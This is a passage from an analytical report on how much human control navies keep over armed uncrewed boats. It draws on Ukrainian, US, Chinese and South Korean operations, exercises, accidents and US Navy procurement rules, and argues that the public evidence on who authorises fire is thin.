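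In his account, the Russian corvette Sergei Kotov was manoeuvring between civilian vessels to escape when five boats hit it in March 2024. The operator's job was to keep telling the corvette apart from the ships around it, in the dark or through a thermal camera. A mistake would have meant attacking the wrong ship.

Other attacks raise the question of whether the target was lawful. Ukrainian officials said in November 2025 that sea drones had struck tankers of Russia's "shadow fleet", which carry oil in breach of sanctions. The commander declined to discuss those attacks. An operator with perfect video can confirm that a boat is approaching the right tanker, but the people who put the tanker on the target list are accountable for whether it was a military objective.

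### What software already does on these boats

Ukrainian officials also advertise a good deal of automation. Defence Intelligence says the basic Magura "supports swarm operations and automatic target tracking". Automatic tracking could mean that a camera stays pointed at a ship while a person steers, or that the boat steers itself at the ship, and Levytska doesn't report which. The newsletter article *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones* claims that three to five Maguras can surround a ship by themselves while people decide when to detonate them. Neither Group 13's commander nor Defence Intelligence has described an attack in which that happened.

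The commander's own summary is that finding targets is "part operator, part AI". He didn't say which part the software does.

The Security Service of Ukraine's (SBU) *Legendary Sea Baby drone handed over to Museum* describes the Sea Baby's heavy machine guns as having "automatic targeting and auto-locking" for use against aircraft. SBU general Ivan Lukashevych said in October 2025 that newer boats had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting and layered self-destruct systems to prevent capture (Euronews, 2025). The self-destruct systems fit the scuttling option in the table, though he didn't say whether losing the communications link triggers them. Guns that aim automatically may still fire only when someone presses a button, as Phalanx does in manual mode, but none of the SBU's public statements establishes whether this is true of the Sea Baby.

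In late July 2026 Group 13 used Maguras to launch small explosive drones, which hit two pieces of Russian radar equipment in Crimea. One was an IFF interrogator, so the attack may have made it slightly harder for the Russians to recognise their own aircraft. Defence Intelligence did not describe how the boats or the drones were controlled at the moment of impact.

### Shots at aircraft and at another drone boat

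Russia began hunting Ukraine's uncrewed boats with helicopters and jets in 2024, and Ukraine responded by arming some of them with missiles. According to Defence Intelligence, the boats shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third on 31 December 2024. The Week's *'They didn't even realise we hit them'* (2025) reported that they used the R-73, an old Soviet heat-seeking air-to-air missile. Ukraine published an intercepted radio call in which a Russian pilot mentions a launch from the water.

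The first claim that drone boats had shot down fighters came on 2 May 2025. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Defence Intelligence, told The War Zone that American Sidewinder missiles fired from Maguras had destroyed two Su-30s. The outlet acknowledged in *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* that it could not verify this, and Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, noted that the footage at first indicated only one hit. Budanov said the unit sent three boats and two of them fired, according to RBC-Ukraine.

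A person probably ordered these launches, since operators control the missile-carrying boats from the same kind of console, but no public record shows the order. The operator can't control either missile after launch. Both steer themselves towards a hot engine regardless of whose aircraft it is, so the main protection against hitting the wrong aircraft is for the operator to identify the target before launch.

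In September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy claimed the first battle between two uncrewed boats. Its Sargan-3000 used a 12.7 mm gun, controlled remotely by a person, to destroy a Russian boat, according to Timpul's *Prima bătălie navală între drone* (2026), which relayed a Kyiv Independent report. The Kyiv Independent could not confirm the claim. This is the clearest Ukrainian statement that a person controlled a gun on such a boat, though the target had nobody aboard.

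Ukraine has widened the campaign. It claims to have hit 105 Russian vessels in the Sea of Azov, and in early September its boats struck the port of Sochi for the first time (Altman, 2026, *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*). More kinds of target and busier harbours give an operator more chances to choose wrongly.

### Russia's drone boats

Nearly everything public about control of Russia's uncrewed boats comes from Ukraine. Group 13's commander said in December 2025 that Russia had carried out several successful operations with them but used them little, because Ukraine has few ships to attack. On 23 June 2026 Ukrainian forces destroyed several boats heading for Ukraine's southwestern coast. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said they carried Starlink terminals because Russia "does not have any other long-range control systems",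 according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says* (2026).

A satellite terminal suggests that someone was steering, or at least watching, but it doesn't show what the boats would have done without a signal. The claim that Russia has no alternative comes from an adversary, and it may become outdated, since recent satellite images appear to show Russia building a harbour for naval drones in Crimea.

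### The American strike on Bandar Abbas

American drone boats were patrolling in the Iran war by March 2026, when military spokesman Captain Tim Hawkins confirmed their use to Reuters, The Free Press Journal reported. In their first acknowledged attack, on 12 July, three Corsairs, 24-foot boats made by the Texas company Saronic, hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, published the official account, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), as a 24-second video with a three-sentence caption. CENTCOM did not say who or what controlled the boats.

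The Aviationist (2026) matched the video to a place deep inside the base, so the boats had passed through a defended harbour. According to Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026), the boats came in from different angles, and the target appears to be a small Ghadir-class submarine out of the water at a dock. The footage stops at the explosions and doesn't show the damage.

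One clip comes from a camera on a boat's bow during the final approach, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026). A recording kept aboard would almost certainly have been destroyed, so the boat was probably transmitting video until shortly before it exploded. A person may therefore have been able to watch, but the video link doesn't prove that this person was steering or could have stopped the attack.

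New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) cites CENTCOM as saying that the boats approached "under autonomous control". Neither CENTCOM's published statement nor the Saronic statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran* (2026) includes such a claim. The Corsair can operate under remote supervision or by itself, and Saronic's tests included operations without communications, according to gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue*.

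Who controlled the boats matters less here than it would in an attack at sea, because a dock doesn't move and planners could have picked it days earlier and checked it from the air. Even if software steered the boats all the way, people would have chosen the target, much as they do for a cruise missile. Someone or something unexpected could still have been at the dock when the boats arrived, and only a live link with an abort command could have dealt with that.

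Accounts also differ on which organisation was in charge. New Atlas credits Task Force 59, the Navy's uncrewed-systems unit in Bahrain. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026), citing USNI, reports that Central Command, not the Navy, ran the strike. If a boat had hit the wrong vessel, an investigator would first have had to establish which commander approved the target and which one decided how the boat would respond if it lost its link.

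### A rescue, mines and the Seahawk

The month before, a Corsair had picked up the two crew members of an Apache helicopter that came down near Oman. It carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard, Hawkins said in Marine Link's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). He said the military chose the boat because it was close and able to do the job. New Atlas calls this an autonomous rescue, but Hawkins didn't describe how the boat was steered. The boat used no force, so the rescue doesn't show who controls an attack. It could still affect the other side's later decisions, because an Iranian crew that sees a Corsair approaching now has to guess whether it is carrying explosives or looking for survivors.

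Official accounts of mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz also give little detail. CENTCOM announced in April 2026 that underwater drones would help clear mines laid by Iran, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication. In October the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said the military had used the drones to remove mines there. Neither account specifies whether a person checked each object before it was destroyed. Finding a mine with sonar involves no force, and blowing one up usually endangers only what is nearby, so a navy could reasonably leave more of this work to software than it would in an attack on a ship.

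The largest uncrewed vessel in these operations is not publicly known to have fired at anything. Cao announced on 14 October that the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had left San Diego in late September with a large uncrewed surface vessel, the first time a carrier group had deployed with one. A person familiar with the ship identified it as the Seahawk, which is 42 m long and displaces 145 tons, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). Cao's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there," doesn't prove that the Seahawk is armed, because the Navy has not disclosed the vessel's identity or payload, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026).

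Leidos, which built the Seahawk, says the carrier's personnel operated it during an exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year. That suggests a person nearby would be responsible for the vessel, at least while the carrier is in contact with it.

In the table, "asserted" means that a participant has described the control without independent confirmation.

| Operation | Control at the moment of force |
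|---|---|
| Magura and Sea Baby attacks on ships | Remote piloting is documented, but the order to detonate is only asserted |
| Magura missiles fired at aircraft, 2024 and 2025 | Asserted in general terms, with no public record of the firing order |
| Sargan-3000 against a Russian boat, 2026 | Asserted by the Ukrainian Navy |
| Russian attack boats, June 2026 | Unknown; remote control inferred from an adversary's claim |
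| Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | Unknown |
| Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Unknown |
| Corsair rescue, June 2026 | No force used |
| Seahawk with the Theodore Roosevelt | No force reported; armament undisclosed |

### Does remote piloting show that navies want a person to decide?

The Black Sea record could mean that commanders insist on a human decision. Ukraine has kept people at the consoles, which have safety switches, even though its boats can track targets automatically. Operators chased a corvette through civilian traffic, where a cruder weapon might have attacked the nearest large ship.

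Human control also makes sense for a force that only wants to hit the target. A Magura costs about $250,000, and one that rams a freighter by mistake is wasted. The operators who redirected their boats to the Tsezar Kunikov were more useful that night than a program that could only follow the original plan. A good pilot improves the odds of success and may also prevent a wrong engagement, so using one doesn't show which mattered more to the commander.

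Group 13's commander told AP that crews will in future launch a boat that searches for a target by itself, separates civilian ships from military ones and makes "more of the decisions". He expects this to improve targeting and reduce operators' work. He is one officer and declined to discuss specific development plans, but he described the operator's present role as a stage in the technology and mentioned no point at which a person must stay involved. The technology is also moving in that direction. Ukrainian companies train small AI models that run on cheap chips aboard the drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and software aboard a boat keeps working when the link to its operator fails.

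Technical limits explain Ukraine's remote piloting better than a settled preference for human control does. The American record is too thin to support either explanation. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024) described uncrewed systems "teamed with manned operators", but that description is general and predates the strike on Bandar Abbas by two years.

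A harder test of human control is a boat that has locked on to a warship, loses its link a kilometre away, and could finish the attack by itself. If its owners have programmed it to turn away, they have given up a target to keep the decision with a person. Neither Ukraine nor the United States has published an example of a boat turning away or continuing its attack in this situation.

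## What exercises and demonstrations show

In an exercise, a navy can jam an armed uncrewed boat's link to its operator close to a target, send a fishing boat across the line of fire and record what the armed boat does, without hurting anyone. Navies hold many exercises with armed uncrewed boats and targeting software, but the ones they publicise seldom test the decision to fire in this way.

### What an informative exercise would include

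Five features would make an exercise good evidence about human control:

- **Jammed links**, at times the crews can't predict, show what a vessel does when its operator can't reach it.
- **Neutral traffic** gives the software and the operator something wrong to shoot at.
- **Time pressure** matters because a person with minutes to approve a shot may check it properly, while a person with 13 seconds may not.
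- **Counted wrong engagements** should include the shots that a safety officer stopped, and the organisers should publish missed engagements beside them.
- **Published stopping rules** set out beforehand how many errors will halt the trial or disqualify the system. Without them, organisers can repeat a run until it works and announce only the last attempt.

The number of trials matters too. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

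highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

To show that its software fires on fewer than one in 100 neutral vessels, a navy would need about 300 encounters with neutral vessels without a wrong shot. It could do this without live weapons by having an unarmed boat patrol a busy strait while the software records every vessel it would have engaged, much as Aegis crews run their doctrine with the weapons off.

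### Missiles and rockets from uncrewed boats

In October 2023 the US Navy fired live weapons from an uncrewed boat in the Middle East for the first time. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) is unusually clear about who authorised fire: an operator ashore "made the engagement decisions". Crewed ships and uncrewed craft together found a target boat, and a Devil Ray uncrewed boat launched small missiles at it, all of which hit. An operator ashore also made the decision to fire in a second round the next month, which included the warship USS Indianapolis.

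A human operator was in the loop but had an easy decision. A photograph in *U.S. 5th Fleet Conducts Unmanned Exercise in the Arabian Gulf* (DVIDS, 2023) shows a task force officer watching the target go into the water from an American minehunter. The Navy's account of the October firings doesn't give the number of shots, the range or how long the operator took.

In July 2024, the United States and South Korea held a joint rocket firing off Hawaii during RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise that the United States hosts every two years. According to the U.S. Navy (2024), a South Korean landing ship launched an American uncrewed boat, and a drone supplied targeting information and checked the damage afterwards. Money Today (2026) reports that all six Korean-made rockets hit, and describes the whole sequence as unmanned, including the target, drone, satellite link and boat. This establishes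 where people were absent, but not who approved the firing. With only six shots, the true hit rate could be as low as 61 per cent, the lower limit at one-sided 95 per cent confidence.

The Pentagon disclosed least about the test with the biggest weapon. In September 2021 it released a short video of Ranger, a converted 59 m supply ship, launching an SM-6 missile from a container on its deck. Scott writes in *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype* that the test probably took place in late 2020 and that a third party provided the targeting data. Ranger therefore carried the launcher, but someone or something else had prepared the decision to fire. The Pentagon didn't publish the test's objectives or reveal who gave the order, so the video is good evidence only that the ship can launch the missile.

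### A gunnery contest

BAE Systems fitted its Nautomate control software to a 14 m fast boat built for a human crew. In one run, the boat patrolled an area, picked out a simulated threat by itself and chased it. In another, an operator identified the target as a threat and approved the engagement before the software aimed and fired a remotely operated gun. According to Naval Today, the gun could fire only at the target the operator had designated.

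BAE, the maker, says the software scored direct hits from about 1 km, while a highly trained former Royal Marine operating the gun by hand had to close to about 500 m for comparable results. It also says the software used less ammunition. The comparison involved only one gunner, and there is no published count of runs or rounds.

The contest measured aiming, and one would expect a stabilised, computer-controlled gun to aim better than a person on a bouncing boat. A person chose the target, so the result does not support letting software do so. If the figures are right, though, the extra 500 m gives the operator about 16 more seconds against an attacker approaching at 60 knots. A navy could use those seconds to let the operator look again, or it could open fire sooner.

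### The attack on the former USS Peleliu

On 17 July 2026, the US Navy attacked a decommissioned amphibious ship with explosive drone boats during the RIMPAC exercise. Accounts disagree about whether people or software controlled the boats. In The War Zone's *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026), an unnamed source said that one boat made the whole attack using "a full autonomy package", Anduril's Lattice software, and a second boat inspected the damage. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) calls the boats "Navy-piloted" and reports that both exploded.

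"Piloted" may be loose wording for sailors who supervised the software. The public record doesn't show whether a person was in the loop, on it or out of it.

Any of these would have been safe that day because, even if the software did select its target, it had very little else to choose from. The hulk displaced nearly 40,000 tons, had nobody aboard and lay more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai. The organisers had first surveyed the area for people, vessels and aircraft, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *U.S., partner nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026).

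At the same exercise, a Saildrone Surveyor fired two missiles through a remotely operated combat system, using target data for a craft standing in for a fast attack boat. The maker, Saildrone (2026), calls the demonstration successful but doesn't report whether either missile hit.

### Advice at supersonic speed

Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway, comes closest to the conditions of ship self-defence. In 2021 the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tested two programs there, Startle and Sycoiea, against live supersonic missiles. Startle monitored the air picture and alerted sailors to possible threats. Sycoiea ranked the threats and recommended a weapon for each, more quickly than "even the most experienced operator", according to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021).

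The software only advised the crew, who still made the decisions. A leading seaman said he had identified missiles faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". His comment is evidence about speed, but neither the Navy's article nor the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* reports how many missiles there were, how many alerts were false or how a crew performed without the software.

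Those results would matter because a sailor with a few seconds left can hardly check a recommendation before acting on it. The trial could have measured automation bias directly by giving the crew some wrong recommendations and counting how many they rejected. The Navy has not reported doing this.

### Trials with less human control

The clearest public case of a human out of the loop comes from China. In 2010, researchers from Harbin Engineering University, with military funding, sent an underwater drone along a set route about 10 m below the surface, apparently in or near the Taiwan Strait. A device elsewhere imitated a submarine's noise. When the drone's sonar picked up the sound, the drone switched to combat mode, moved in a hexagonal pattern to listen from several directions, classified the source, and hit it with an unarmed torpedo. The South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret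 programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* quotes the team as describing the "complete absence of humans".

The researchers published this only in 2021, and they chose what to reveal. A test with one torpedo and one imitation submarine can't show what the drone would do near a neutral submarine. This uncertainty matters more for a drone than for the American CAPTOR mine, which also recognised submarines by sound but stayed where it was laid. The ban China proposed in 2018 would probably not cover the drone.

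South Korea's recent trials keep people involved, but how much is unclear. In a 2026 demonstration by the arms maker LIG D&A, an imaginary enemy vessel crossed the Northern Limit Line, the disputed sea boundary with North Korea. The uncrewed boat Haegum 3 fired warning shots, then fired to disable the vessel, and a smaller boat rammed it. Herald Business reports that human decision-making was "reduced to a minimum" and the event combined real boats with simulation.

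A minimum could mean one approval for each step or one for the whole sequence. This matters because warning shots are meant to give the other crew a chance to turn away, and someone has to judge whether they have. Fishing boats work near that line, and a skipper with a broken engine might look much like one ignoring a warning.

In August the South Korean navy and Hanwha Systems used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan a search for mines off Busan. The uncrewed boats only simulated the sweeping, Quwa reports. The navy called the event a combat experiment. Hanwha called it a demonstration, which fits better because simulated sweeping can't show whether the plan would have missed a mine.

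### An opponent who fights back

In September 2025, Ukrainian officers led the opposing "red" team against NATO forces at REPMUS, an annual exercise off Portugal for uncrewed naval systems, and the organisers jammed the participants' drones. Most demonstrations have neither feature. Defense News' *Ukraine navy, a battle-tested force, plays enemy in NATO drone drill* (2025) reports that the jamming took place every day between five and six in the evening. Crews can prepare for jamming at a fixed hour, which an enemy wouldn't offer, but it is still a better test than running the exercise with a link that always works.

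*How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises* (Kovalchuk, 2026) cites a German newspaper report that the red team "sank" at least one allied frigate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has no large warships. It just sank NATO frigate in drills* (2026) gives the number as five in its headline but "at least one" in its text. It also reports that the frigate's crew didn't realise the drones had hit the ship. All these claims come from participants. During the exercise, a Portuguese captain told reporters that "the question is not who is winning".

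If the accounts are right, the frigate's crew completely failed to engage the attackers. There is no matching figure for how often the defenders would have fired by mistake, such as on a fishing boat or one of their own drones. A navy that hears only about the attackers it missed has a reason to loosen its firing rules but no way to measure how many more mistaken firings would result.

RIMPAC 2026 also ended with a free-play phase, in which the two sides reacted to each other instead of following a script (Breaking Defense, 2026). No count of mistaken shots from it is public either.

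### Loss of control off California

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 revealed more than most of the successes. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat shot forward and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, published by DefenseScoop, quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command". The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether a person or a machine had sent it. The Navy halted the activity and added safety procedures.

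The second accident was the July collision in which one drone boat vaulted over another. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers, L3Harris.

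Tests are partly meant to find faults in prototypes, and neither accident involved a weapon. But both happened without enemy jamming, and the first boat wasn't supposed to be moving under its own power. The Navy announced Digital Talon itself, while the public learned of both accidents through anonymous sources. Anyone who relies on official releases will therefore see a record that is much too favorable.

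### Why exercises understate the danger

Publicity also influences which exercises take place. MarineLink's opinion article *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* argues that the Navy must show a sceptical Congress that uncrewed boats "actually do something useful". A demonstration held for that purpose is poorly suited to finding errors. The article praises one in which a single operator, "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", directed three boats to swarm a target, and it appears to treat the difference between those two roles as of little importance.

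Unrecorded interventions by safety officers also make trial results look better. An officer is right to stop a run when a gun swings towards the wrong boat, but if nobody records the incident, the results will show only that there were no wrong engagements.

Crews in an exercise also know that an attack is coming. Suppose that software recognises every missile but mistakes 1 per cent of harmless contacts for missiles. In an exercise with 10 missiles and 10 harmless contacts, it would probably raise no false alarms. On a long patrol with one missile among 1,000 harmless contacts, it would raise about 10. A three-week exercise cannot reproduce how used the crew of USS Stark had grown to harmless Iraqi flights.

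None of the organisers has published a count of wrong engagements or a stopping rule. On the other three features, REPMUS does best on jamming and Formidable Shield on time pressure. In the table, "not reported" means the public accounts don't mention the feature, although the organisers may have included it.

| Event | Who authorised fire | Jammed links | Neutral traffic | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
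| Chinese UUV, 2010 | Nobody; the software fired | No operator to cut off | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ranger, about 2020 | Not disclosed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Formidable Shield, 2021 | The crew, on software's advice | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, from supersonic missiles |
| Digital Talon, 2023 | Operator ashore | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
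| RIMPAC rockets, 2024 | Not disclosed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| REPMUS, 2025 | Not reported; the sinkings were simulated | Yes, at a fixed hour | Not reported | Some, from a live opponent |
| Peleliu, 2026 | Accounts differ | Not reported | Surveyed for beforehand | Little, against an abandoned hulk |
| Haegum 3, 2026 | Unclear; human decisions "reduced to a minimum" | Not reported | Not reported | Simulated escalation |
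| BAE Systems fast boat | Operator | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

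## What purchases, contracts and test rules show

When a navy buys a vessel, it has to tell the builder in a requirement document what the vessel must do, whereas it can leave the awkward parts out of a demonstration. Builders set their prices by this document and testers check the finished vessel against it, so its wording has practical consequences that a speech or promotional video lacks.

### What a requirement document can reveal

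Six details bear on human control:

- who can release a weapon, and whether the launcher will fire without that person's command
- how long the vessel must operate without contact
- what the vessel and its weapons do when contact fails
- how accurately the software must identify other vessels
- what the vessel records about its own decisions
- whether it has room for a crew.

The wording on lost contact affects whether a vessel can fire unsupervised. If the document requires the launcher to lock itself after 60 seconds without a coded signal from the operator, an enemy who jams the link can stop the vessel from firing, but the vessel won't fire unsupervised. If the document only requires the vessel to carry on with its task, the builder can leave the launcher ready. An accuracy figure would roughly show how many wrong engagements the navy accepts. If software recognises the required 99 per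 cent of merchant ships, it will misidentify an average of one in a strait that holds 100.

Requirements establish what a vessel can do, but commanders may forbid crews to use some of those capabilities, as the US Navy did for years with the automatic mode of Aegis. Navies also keep some requirements secret, so a public text that doesn't mention weapon release may have a classified annex that covers it.

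### A promise about weapon release

The US Navy's clearest public commitment to human control of weapons concerns the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, which it never put into production. The ship was to be 60 to 90 m long, with 16 to 32 missile tubes. In June 2021, three senior officials told a Senate subcommittee that it would operate "under the positive control of a man-in-the-loop" when using weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*.

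The sentence describes operations that the vessel would carry out "initially" alongside crewed warships, and its wording leaves unclear whether human control was also meant only for the start. The Congressional Research Service says the Navy also wanted the vessel to be capable of fully autonomous operation.

In a 2019 email to the research service, the Navy also gave "in the loop" an unusual definition: continuous or near-continuous "observation and/or control" of the vessel by an operator, which includes someone who only watches. The 2021 testimony was stronger because it referred specifically to weapons and to "positive control", which ordinarily means that nothing happens without an order. But in 2025 the Navy merged the programme into another one, and neither that programme's published requirements nor the 2026 notice repeats the promise.

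### The conditions Congress set

Congress has put limits on these vessels for years, mainly because its defence committees doubted that the Navy was allowing enough time to develop the technology and work out how to use it. The Navy slowed the large-vessel programme in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023).

One condition, in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227*, part of the annual defence act, barred the Navy from fitting an offensive weapon to a covered vessel until 30 days after the secretary of defense had certified that the vessel would comply with the law of armed conflict and explained in detail how. The condition didn't require a human in the loop, and it didn't apply to a purely defensive gun. But it would have made the Pentagon write down its reasoning for a particular vessel,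 which the published parts of Directive 3000.09's senior review don't require. It is unclear whether the condition covers the medium vessels the Navy is now buying.

The defence act of December 2025 requires the propulsion and electrical systems of a medium or large uncrewed vessel to each run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without any maintenance before the Navy can accept the vessel. Until the Navy certifies that they have passed, it may pay most builders no more than 80 per cent of the contract's financing. These sections of the act, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), do not tie payment to how well the vessel identifies a target or how it behaves when its link fails, and passing the test does not necessarily mean that a vessel may act for a month without an operator.

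A separate limit, U.S. Congress' *Limitation on Use of Funds for Certain Navy Software*, withheld money for the Navy's own autonomy and control software until the Navy gave the committees documents that included the original delivery schedule. The schedule would help Congress spot delays, but it wouldn't show whether the software identifies ships correctly.

The 2025 act also discouraged crew spaces by barring the Navy from contracting for the first batch of its new Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC) until it certified that the vessels would have no support systems for people. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* points out that earlier test vessels, such as Ranger, could carry a crew when needed. Removing the berths saves money and space, but it means a navy that distrusts the communications link in a crowded strait can't easily put a weapons officer aboard temporarily.

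### What the 2025 requirements asked for

The MASC requirements that the Navy published in July 2025 are the most detailed public text on what it wants from such a vessel. The main version had to carry at least two 40-foot shipping containers. With 25 tonnes aboard, it had to cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots or more, which takes up to 100 hours. According to press reports, the weapons container would probably be a four-cell launcher for missiles such as the SM-6 and Tomahawk.

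The people in charge would sit at a control station ashore or on another ship. The Navy strongly wanted a station that let an operator control several vessels at once, which would lower costs but leave the operator less attention for each vessel.

If the vessel lost contact, it should be able to "safely continue the mission". The phrase appears in a paragraph about avoiding collisions, so the Navy was probably thinking of navigation. But the mission of a vessel full of missiles may be to launch them, and the text doesn't distinguish navigation from firing. A vessel without long-range sensors would need someone else to send it a target, so losing the link would usually prevent an attack unless the operator had already loaded the target.

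The same paragraph required the vessel to avoid collisions when radio emissions "are not permitted". The Navy therefore expects periods of deliberate silence as well as jamming. A silent vessel can still receive an order, but it can't send camera images to the operator, so a person could approve a shot without a current picture from the vessel that fires it.

The vessel also had to classify other ships by itself, but only as far as the international collision rules require. Those rules distinguish, for example, a fishing vessel from a sailing vessel, because the type of vessel affects which one gives way. Software that did this perfectly could still be unable to tell a hostile frigate from a neutral one.

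| Detail | What the public American documents contain |
|---|---|
| Who releases weapons | A man in the loop, in the 2021 testimony; nothing in the 2025 requirements or the 2026 notice |
| Time without contact | No figure |
| Behaviour when contact fails | Safely continue the mission (2025) |
| Identification accuracy | No figure; classification only for the collision rules (2025) |
| Event recording | Nothing in the 2025 requirements or the 2026 notice |
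| Crew spaces | Berths for eight as a low-priority wish (July 2025); ruled out for the first MASC batch (December 2025) |

### The 2026 marketplace

The Navy cancelled MASC over the following winter and replaced it in March 2026 with what it calls a marketplace for medium vessels. Companies bring designs they have largely paid for themselves, and those that pass a sea test can win production or service contracts without another competition. According to TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, the Navy wanted to reduce lengthy prototyping. The clause on crew spaces may no longer apply, because it named MASC's first batch.

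In May the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies for the sea tests, including Leidos and Saronic, the maker of the Corsair boats used against Iran. The Navy chose them from more than two dozen submissions, and the trials were due to run from June to October, according to SOFX's *US Navy Names Seven Contractors for At-Sea MUSV Prototype Testing* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the companies must prove that their vessels can carry heavy payloads on long-range missions.

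The U.S. Navy's published notice, *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems (FoS) program* (2026), calls only for companies that can pass "an MUSV autonomy and vessel performance test" and does not mention weapon control. The Navy could have put more detailed conditions in the attachments, which include a statement of work and a test plan.

The omission has an innocent explanation. In April Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets the requirements for surface ships, told senators that the Navy would write a "relatively modest" set for the vessel and a separate set for the payloads, with an annex for each mission describing what goes in the container. A rule on who can fire would fit naturally in the annex for a missile launcher. At the time, the Navy had one specific payload requirement, from the Pacific Fleet, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony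 on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026).

But this arrangement also lets the Navy choose and buy the hulls before it settles how a person will control the weapons. Rebecca Gassler, who runs the purchases, told the same hearing that the Navy wanted about 30 vessels in the first buy and about 70 in all. A shipbuilding plan published in May includes 47 by 2031, ExecutiveGov reports. If the control stations or links later prove too weak for reliable human approval, the Navy will own dozens of vessels and have a strong reason to relax the approval rule.

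The hearing provided little of the missing information. Trinque said that the Navy's approach used local autonomy "without sacrificing the accountability" of command at sea, and that crewed ships would ensure control in the hardest fighting. The word "human" doesn't appear in the transcript's index. Senators asked about money, shipyards and how to count the fleet's vessels. They may have asked about weapons in the classified hearings they held on uncrewed systems earlier in the year.

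Some marketplace vessels may also have civilian operators. In their written testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) say the Navy is considering contractor-run vessels, some owned by the contractor and others by the government. This is unremarkable for surveillance or cargo, but it would be a problem for an armed vessel because civilian contractors don't meet the legal conditions for a warship's commander and crew. The testimony doesn't specify which missions a contractor could carry out.

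### What faster approvals change

Officials can shorten an approval process by accepting more risk or by removing pointless paperwork, and outsiders may not be able to tell which they did. Three Pentagon decisions illustrate this.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that by the start of July 2026 Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to senior leaders. ExecutiveGov describes the job as overseeing drone and counter-drone investments and operations across the department. The Navy had made a similar change the previous December, when it gave Gassler programmes that had been spread over about 20 offices. One manager can settle disputes faster and is easier to hold responsible for a bad purchase. The appointment doesn't remove the senior review of autonomous weapons or change who may order a ship to fire.

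Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons goes further by making officials account for delay. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues.

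Officials must explain a rejection, but ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for an approval, so an official who is unsure has less work to do if he approves the request. This is evidence that the Pentagon wants its staff to accept more risk when they approve equipment, though some of the rejected requests may have deserved approval.

The memorandum has limited relevance to ships. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its policies are meant to speed up defences for bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic assets. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the weapons. One provision could still affect a fleet. If the Army has already reviewed a counter-drone gun for use at an airfield, a navy office might have to argue that firing it from a moving deck surrounded by fishing boats is a different use.

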